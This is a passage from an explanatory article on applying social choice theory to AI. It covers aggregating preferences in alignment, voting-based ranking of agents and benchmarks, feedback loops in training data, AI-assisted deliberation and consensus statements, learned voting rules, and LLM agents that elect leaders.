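The Borda count can also fail minorities with strong preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of low-income students who care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, a form of US student aid. Training on comparisons gives too little weight to very strong preferences like theirs. The Borda count favors broadly acceptable options, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this could help explain why some models feel bland, like "the safe average".

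*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the methods by average satisfaction. In its model, people choose more consistently when their preference is stronger, so their comparisons carry some information about intensity. A number β measures how strongly choices depend on satisfaction. The paper scores each method by the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to what the method delivers. For large β, this ratio is about β/2 for maximal lotteries and at least about β for Borda. No method can get below β/2 if each person makes only one comparison.

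These theorems favour maximal lotteries, but they also show how far any method can fall short of the best possible average. When β is 10, even a maximal lottery may deliver only a fifth of that average. The bounds describe worst cases, so they do not establish which method would please more people in ordinary use.

A more basic objection is that the 45 who prefer B get nothing. A random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and follows their first choice, would return A 55% of the time and B 45%. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that a language model before tuning already behaves a little like this, with each person's influence depending on how much text they wrote. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a training method intended to give each group influence in proportion to its size.

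Choosing answers at random also has drawbacks. In the three-way cycle, two thirds of people would prefer some other answer to whichever one the lottery picks, and a user who asks twice may get conflicting replies. Such conflicts could matter for medical advice, though they hardly matter for favourite colours. Maximal lotteries are most convincing when several answers are acceptable and the main aim is to keep training from making an arbitrary one the standard reply.

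### Benchmarks as voters

Several AI leaderboards use the same mathematics. They fit the Bradley–Terry formula, which also underlies the Elo ratings used in chess, to votes between two models' answers.

In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), Lanctot, Larson and colleagues propose treating each test as a voter that ranks the AI agents by their results. A voting rule then combines the rankings. This avoids comparing scores on different scales, such as seconds in a race and points in a game.

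The paper illustrates a weakness of Elo with three agents and five events. Agent C beats A and B in three events each, so it is the Condorcet winner. But A beats B in four events, and Elo gives A and C the same rating.

Clones also distort Elo. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. If the pool contains ten copies of B, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time. Developers often release several versions of one model, so this is a practical concern.

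Of the nine voting rules the researchers compared, only maximal lotteries had all three properties they considered most relevant. The method provably selects a Condorcet winner if there is one, resists clones, and keeps the same winner when combining two sets of tests that agree on it. But the choice of rule often made little difference to which agent ranked first. All nine rules put the same agent first across 54 Atari games and GPT-4 first among 25 language models on eight tasks.

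Nash averaging, an earlier method based on game theory, gives the most weight to tests on which the agents do badly. For the language models, it placed 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, the only task GPT-4 did not win, and so produced a tie between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Voting uses every test but ignores the margin of victory, so an agent that narrowly wins five tests beats one that wins four by large margins.

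Maximal lotteries are also sensitive to who votes, as Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*. In their example, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1. All these preferences have the same margin. The lottery puts all its weight on model 1 if English speakers make up 51% of the voters, but gives models 1 and 3 about 49.5% each if they make up 49%.

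On real votes from the LMArena leaderboard, the maximal lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was strongest overall but did less well on prompts in some languages. Khalaf and colleagues propose a lottery that maximises the worst result across groups of users, and it spread its weight over four models. This protects smaller groups better, though someone still has to decide which groups count.

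### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Many voting rules assume that every voter ranks every option, but real evaluation data have large gaps. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for such data. According to Larson's curriculum vitae, the paper won the best paper award at AAMAS 2025, a major conference on multi-agent systems.

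The method gives each agent x a rating θₓ. For every recorded judgment that x ranks above y, it adds a loss of

1/(1 + e^((θₓ − θᵧ)/τ)),

where τ controls how sharply the loss changes. The loss is close to 0 if x has a much higher rating than y, and close to 1 if the ratings are the wrong way round. The total is therefore a smooth count of the judgments that the ranking contradicts. Smoothness lets a computer reduce it step by step with gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

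The 55 voters who rank A above B each contribute a loss of s, and the 45 who rank B above A each contribute 1 − s, so the total for this pair is 55s + 45(1 − s), or 45 + 10s. Raising A's rating lowers s and therefore the total. The same is true of A and C, so A's rating rises to the maximum allowed. This is the core of the paper's theorem that the lowest possible loss gives any Condorcet winner the top rating.

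Elo instead penalises confident mistakes without limit, because it is designed to predict how often each agent wins. This is useful for forecasting a match, but here it puts B first, even though the order B, A, C contradicts 100 of the 300 pairwise judgments and A, B, C contradicts 90.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the lowest loss, since it can get stuck. Lanctot and colleagues tested this on 12,680 sets of rankings from PrefLib, an archive of data from elections, sports and other sources. Where a Condorcet winner existed, the method put it first in 92 to 100% of cases with up to 500 options, depending on the number of options, and in 56% of cases with more than 500.

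In simulated tournaments, the new method came closest to the true ranking when at least 59% of the pairs of players had never met. The researchers then used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game, played by 52,958 people. They built rankings from most of the games and tested them on the rest. The new method did slightly better than Elo, getting an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs in each game wrong, compared with 8.34 for Elo. Random guessing would get 10.5 wrong.

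A follow-up by Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, studies how to rank agents well with as few tests as possible. Elo was consistently reliable despite its theoretical flaws. On Atari data with eight agents and 57 games, the average error in finding and ordering the best three agents was 0.019 for Soft Condorcet Optimization, 0.033 for Elo and 0.043 for maximal lotteries. Averaging scores was among the best methods on artificial data but the worst on Atari, with an average error of 0.242.

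The Atari comparison is somewhat biased towards Soft Condorcet Optimization. There was no independent true ranking, so the researchers used the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise results, which is what the method is designed to find. The Diplomacy test is better evidence because it measures predictions about new games. Elo remains a reasonable choice for an evaluator who mainly wants a good ranking with little computation, and the case for replacing it is strongest when clones or Condorcet winners matter.

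### When selected outputs become training data

Voting models of alignment usually treat training as a single decision. But people share some of a model's outputs online, and developers may train later models on them. *The Alignment Game*, by Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), studies what happens if this cycle continues indefinitely. Larson is again a co-author.

Their model has two participants: the Owner, who represents the developer, and the Public. In each round, the Owner selects some of an AI model's outputs, and a new AI model learns from the selection. The Public then selects from the new model's outputs by sharing or upvoting them, and these join the training data. Both select according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so each is more likely to select the outputs it prefers.

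Even a modest preference compounds quickly. Suppose outputs are split evenly between two kinds, and one kind wins 73% of comparisons with the other. If each round of selection picks the winner of a random pair, the favoured kind grows to 62% of outputs after one round and 93% after five.

Falahati and colleagues prove that if the Owner and the Public share any favourite answers, only those remain in the long run. For example, if the Owner is equally happy with answers of two to four words and the Public with answers of four to six, every answer ends up four words long. If they share no favourites, the Owner's remain and the Public only chooses among them.

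They also prove that, whenever the two sets of favourites differ, no process of this type can have all three of these desirable properties: keeping some of what only the Owner likes and some of what only the Public likes, giving both equal influence, and reaching a result that does not depend on the starting data.

These theorems assume fixed preferences and models that learn their training data perfectly. The researchers ran a simulation with points on a plane, then a test with GPT-2, a 2019 language model, in which each side had a preferred range of answer lengths. When both wanted four words, the average length settled at four within ten rounds. It also settled around four when their ranges did not overlap. However, the paper gives the Owner's range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so it is unclear how well this result fits the theorem.

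The most important assumption is that selected outputs eventually swamp the original data. Falahati and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models can avoid collapse if developers keep old data and add to it, while replacing the data speeds up collapse. The theorems would not apply to a developer who keeps a substantial share of fresh human writing in every round.

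## Helping groups deliberate and design their rules

The voting rules in the previous section take people's preferences as given. Deliberation is structured discussion in which participants may change their preferences before a decision. Larson told AIhub that some voting rules represent groups very well but are difficult to compute and hard to explain, even to an expert. She said that if a group instead puts its effort into discussing the issue well, "you can get away with something really simple" for the vote.

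### Two seats and ten voters

Suppose ten people must choose two of three projects, and each may approve as many as they like. Six approve A and B, and four approve only C. Approval voting selects the projects with the most approvals, so A and B win with six each, and the other four voters get no project they approved.

Proportional approval voting counts a voter's second winner as half, their third as a third, and so on. Electing A and B then scores 6 × 1.5 = 9. Electing C with either A or B scores 10, because each of the ten voters gets one winner, so C takes a seat. A drawback of this rule is that it compares whole committees instead of single options, and 50 candidates for five seats can form more than two million committees.

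Now suppose that discussion leads three of the six to approve C as well. C then has seven approvals and A and B still have six each, so plain approval voting now also elects C with either A or B. Everyone approves of at least one of the two winners, whereas the most popular pair before the discussion left four people unrepresented.

But the result depends on who changes their mind. If the four had instead dropped C and approved A and B, approval voting would have elected A and B with ten approvals each. Everyone would be satisfied according to the new ballots, but they would not show whether the four had been persuaded or worn down.

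### Simulated discussions

In *Deliberation and Voting in Approval-Based Multi-Winner Elections*, Mehra, Sreenivas and Larson (2023) tested the idea on simulated elections in which 100 voters chose five winners from 50 candidates. Eighty voters belonged to a majority with similar tastes and 20 to a minority with different ones. Every voter gave each candidate a value between 0 and 1 and approved roughly their top ten.

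In the discussions, voters took turns stating their values honestly. A listener ignored a speaker's value for a candidate if it was too far from their own, and otherwise moved part of the way towards it. For example, suppose a listener values a candidate at 0.4 and a speaker says 0.8. If the listener tolerates that gap and gives the speaker a weight of a quarter, the listener's new value is 0.5. Listeners gave speakers from their own side at least as much weight as speakers from the other side.

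The researchers compared approval voting with three other rules. Two were proportional: proportional approval voting and the method of equal shares, which gives every voter the same budget to spend on candidates they approve. The third, the Chamberlin–Courant rule, maximises the number of voters who approve at least one winner.

One of their measures combines total satisfaction with the number of voters who approve at least one winner, each relative to the best possible committee. A perfect score is 1. These are the averages for approval voting over 10,000 elections:

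| Discussion before the vote | Combined score | Winners initially favoured by the minority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.838 | 0 |
| One round, majority and minority apart | 0.880 | 0.20 |
| One round, random groups | 0.952 | 0.30 |
| One round, groups that mirror the population | 0.953 | 0.48 |
| Five rounds, new random groups each time | 0.984 | 0.65 |

Without discussion, proportional approval voting scored 0.920 and the method of equal shares scored 0.917. Ordinary approval voting scored higher than both when voters had first talked in mixed groups, but not when the majority and minority had talked separately.

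This supports Larson's claim, but the comparison favors it. The proportional rules also did better when their voters talked first. And the scores after discussion use the voters' new preferences, which the model is designed to move closer together, and voters who agree more are easier to satisfy under almost any rule.

The last column is a tougher test because it uses voters' initial preferences. Under proportional representation, a 20% minority would get one of the five seats. With five rounds of mixed discussion, it got about two thirds of a seat. Only a discussion among all 100 voters at once came close, at 0.92 seats, and that would rarely be practical.

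Discussion could also make results less proportional. Under the standard Mehra and colleagues used, if 40% of voters all approve the same two candidates, for example, at least one of those voters must approve at least two of the five winners. Approval voting met this standard in 99.5% of elections without discussion and in 96.4% when the two sides talked separately, which made each side more united.

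The Chamberlin–Courant rule met the standard in 62.5% of elections without discussion, 92.7% after one round in groups that mirrored the population, and 31.4% after five rounds in random groups. This rule gives no credit for a voter's second approved winner. Once most voters share a favourite, electing that candidate covers them all, and electing others they approve of adds little to the committee's score, even when those voters deserve more seats.

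### Writing a statement word by word

A vote needs a list of options, but a group may instead want a statement that everyone can accept. Larson gave the example of Polis, an online platform that gathers participants' opinions and looks for points of consensus. She admires it but has not worked on it. She said her own group had done preliminary work on such tools but had not deployed any.

Part of that work is a method from *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) that treats each token a language model writes, a word or part of a word, as a small collective decision. A base model proposes a few possible next tokens. For each participant, a language model prompted with that person's written opinion then gives every proposed token a probability, which serves as a measure of how well it suits them. The chosen token is added to the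 text, and the process repeats.

Suppose the next token could be "must" or "should". One participant's model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and the other's gives 0.1 and 0.25. "Must" has the higher average, but "should" has the higher minimum. Blair and Larson aim for the statement that is best for the participant it serves worst. Always taking the safest next token can produce vague text, so their method looks further ahead. The more successful version, beam search, keeps the four most promising partial statements at every step.

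Blair and Larson also consider choosing among complete statements by lottery. Here, a lottery is fair if no subgroup could use its proportional share of the probability to make one of its members better off and none worse off. Suppose two of three participants value only statement X and the third values only Y. Their lottery picks X two thirds of the time, whereas a maximal lottery would always pick X. They prove that their lottery is fair among the statements it considers, but they have no such guarantee for the single statement.

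They tested the single statements using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 3 is like choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. Each statement's score was its perplexity for the participant it served worst, so lower was better.

| Method | Average score on three issues |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Looking four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four ordinary drafts | 6.35 |
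| Habermas Machine, run on a comparable model | 9.67 |
| Habermas Machine, original statements | 15.69 |

The Habermas Machine, an earlier system, drafts whole statements, chooses among them with a voting procedure and revises the result after critiques. The original statements came from a different language model, which may explain their poor score.

The test also favours beam search, because the same model guided the search and graded the results. When Blair and Larson generated statements with one model and graded them with another, beam search scored 10.16, while writing five drafts and keeping the best scored 7.67 (lower is better). With 50 drafts, the simpler method also beat beam search when GPT-4.1 ranked the statements on each participant's behalf. The evidence for word-by-word search is much weaker than the main results suggest, though the method may still be useful for proving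 things about fairness.

People did not rate the new statements either. Blair and Larson did check their measure against ratings that 42 people had given to existing statements about abortion. The match improved when the model was given more of a person's opinion, but it remained fairly weak.

The evidence on this point is stronger for the Habermas Machine. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), it outperformed human mediators at helping real participants find common ground and left groups less divided. After participants gave critiques, though, it tended to give minority views too much weight. Blair and Larson advise treating their own method's statements as material for further discussion, not as binding decisions, until researchers understand the method better.

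### From simulated participants to real ones

Simulations can reveal consequences of a design that are hard to predict, such as repeated discussion making the Chamberlin–Courant rule less proportional, but they only show what would happen if people behaved like the model.

Language models do not yet close this gap. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared agents with the participants in a real 2017 deliberation on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers gave the agents the participants' survey records and had them debate in 83 groups of six. The agents did not reproduce the participants' starting opinions or the way those opinions changed. Debating did not consistently bring them closer to the real results than monologues in which they heard nobody else.

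Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, studied 879 people in two experiments. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss by text how to divide money among three charities, and their choices helped determine where $7,200 in real donations went. In the larger experiment, with 675 people, some discussions had an AI facilitator and others did not.

The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having them. The most common reason they gave was inclusion, although participation did not become more equal. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where these shifts occurred.

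This study is only a weak test of Larson's claim. Five minutes of text chat is far from a citizens' assembly, and groups already had a reason to agree because those that agreed more had more influence over the donations. But the study does reveal a gap in the 2023 simulations, where only the voters influence one another. Whoever runs a real discussion may also influence its outcome without anyone noticing.

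### Learning rules from data

Larson's next idea is to use machine learning to look for new institutions, meaning the rules that shape agents' behaviour. Institutions are one of the four capabilities in the 2020 paper. She told AIhub that she had no concrete results yet and connected the idea to work by a former student, Ben, presumably her co-author Ben Armstrong.

Voting researchers mostly work axiomatically, which means they start from properties a good rule should have and work out which rules have them. Dafoe and colleagues had already asked in 2020 whether this approach could be combined with data, citing two of Larson's papers. In one, she and Greg d'Eon compared axioms with how people actually divide rewards. In the other, according to *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024), she and Armstrong trained neural networks on a single axiom, that a rule must elect a Condorcet winner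 if there is one.

In *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025) extended this to 13 axioms and to elections with several winners. They measured how often a rule violates an axiom, rather than whether it ever can. For each of many artificial elections with 50 voters, they used a computer to search every possible committee for the one that violated the fewest axioms. They then trained neural networks to pick those committees. The results below are for elections with seven candidates.

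| Rule | Average rate of violations |
|---|---|
| Best possible committee | 0.9% |
| Learned rule | 1.7% |
| Borda count | 2.1% |
| Approval voting | 3.9% |
| Proportional approval voting | 4.3% |
| Method of equal shares | 4.9% |
| Chamberlin–Courant | 19.5% |
| Random committee | 23.7% |

The learned rule did best, but its lead over the Borda count comes from one axiom, the committee version of the Condorcet requirement, which Borda violated 12.5% of the time and the learned rule 1.5%. Borda did better on the other 12 axioms, with an average violation rate of 1.3% against the learned rule's 1.7%. The choice between them therefore depends on how much that one axiom matters. In the same table, approval voting did slightly better than both proportional rules, which gives Larson's case for simple rules some support that does not depend on discussion.

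On real ballots, the learned rule's violation rate was 10.2%, compared with 30.3% for random committees. Caiata and colleagues note that the artificial elections used for training did not fully match the real ones.

This is still well short of Larson's goal of rules under which learning agents behave well even as the rules change. In these experiments the ballots are the same under every rule, whereas real agents might vote differently once they understood the rule.

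### Elected leaders

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested an institution on agents that could respond to it. The study builds on the GovSim simulation of shared resources. It comes from outside Larson's group, although Joel Leibo co-wrote both it and the 2020 paper.

Eight agents shared a resource for up to six cycles. In groups with elections, four of the agents were candidates with personalities that ranged from altruistic to competitive. In each cycle the candidates proposed policies and the other four agents voted. The winner's policy guided the group, but agents could ignore it. Across all the models tested, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than groups without leaders and survived 128.6% longer.

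The results for GPT-4o agents that had instructions to be honest give a fuller picture:

| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived | Equality (1 = equal shares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| Permanent, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 |

A permanent leader whose personality favoured the group did better than elected leaders on every measure. Elections outperformed permanent leadership on average only because the average gives equal weight to good and bad leaders. Elections were useful here because they protected the group against a bad leader when nobody knew in advance who would be a good one. Voters were good at avoiding bad leaders, and competitive candidates often got no votes.

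The comparison with leaderless groups is weaker evidence about voting itself, because those groups also lacked written policies and a leader's report on the harvest, either of which could have helped. Still, the result is more encouraging than that of the fishery experiment, in which agents voted down rules that would have saved them.

### Rules that people can check

People might not accept a learned rule even if it works well. Dafoe and colleagues warned that machine learning could produce institutions that perform better but are harder to explain and to prove things about. They asked how much people value democratic procedures for their results and how much for their simplicity and transparency. They thought growing mistrust of elections in several countries suggested that simplicity and transparency matter a great deal.

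Caiata and colleagues accept that their neural networks are unsuitable where people need to understand and rely on the rule. They therefore also used a computer to adjust the points that a Borda-style rule gives for each place on a ballot. With seven candidates, this reduced the average rate of violations from 2.2% to 1.9%, nearly as much as the neural network did, and anyone could still check the count by hand.
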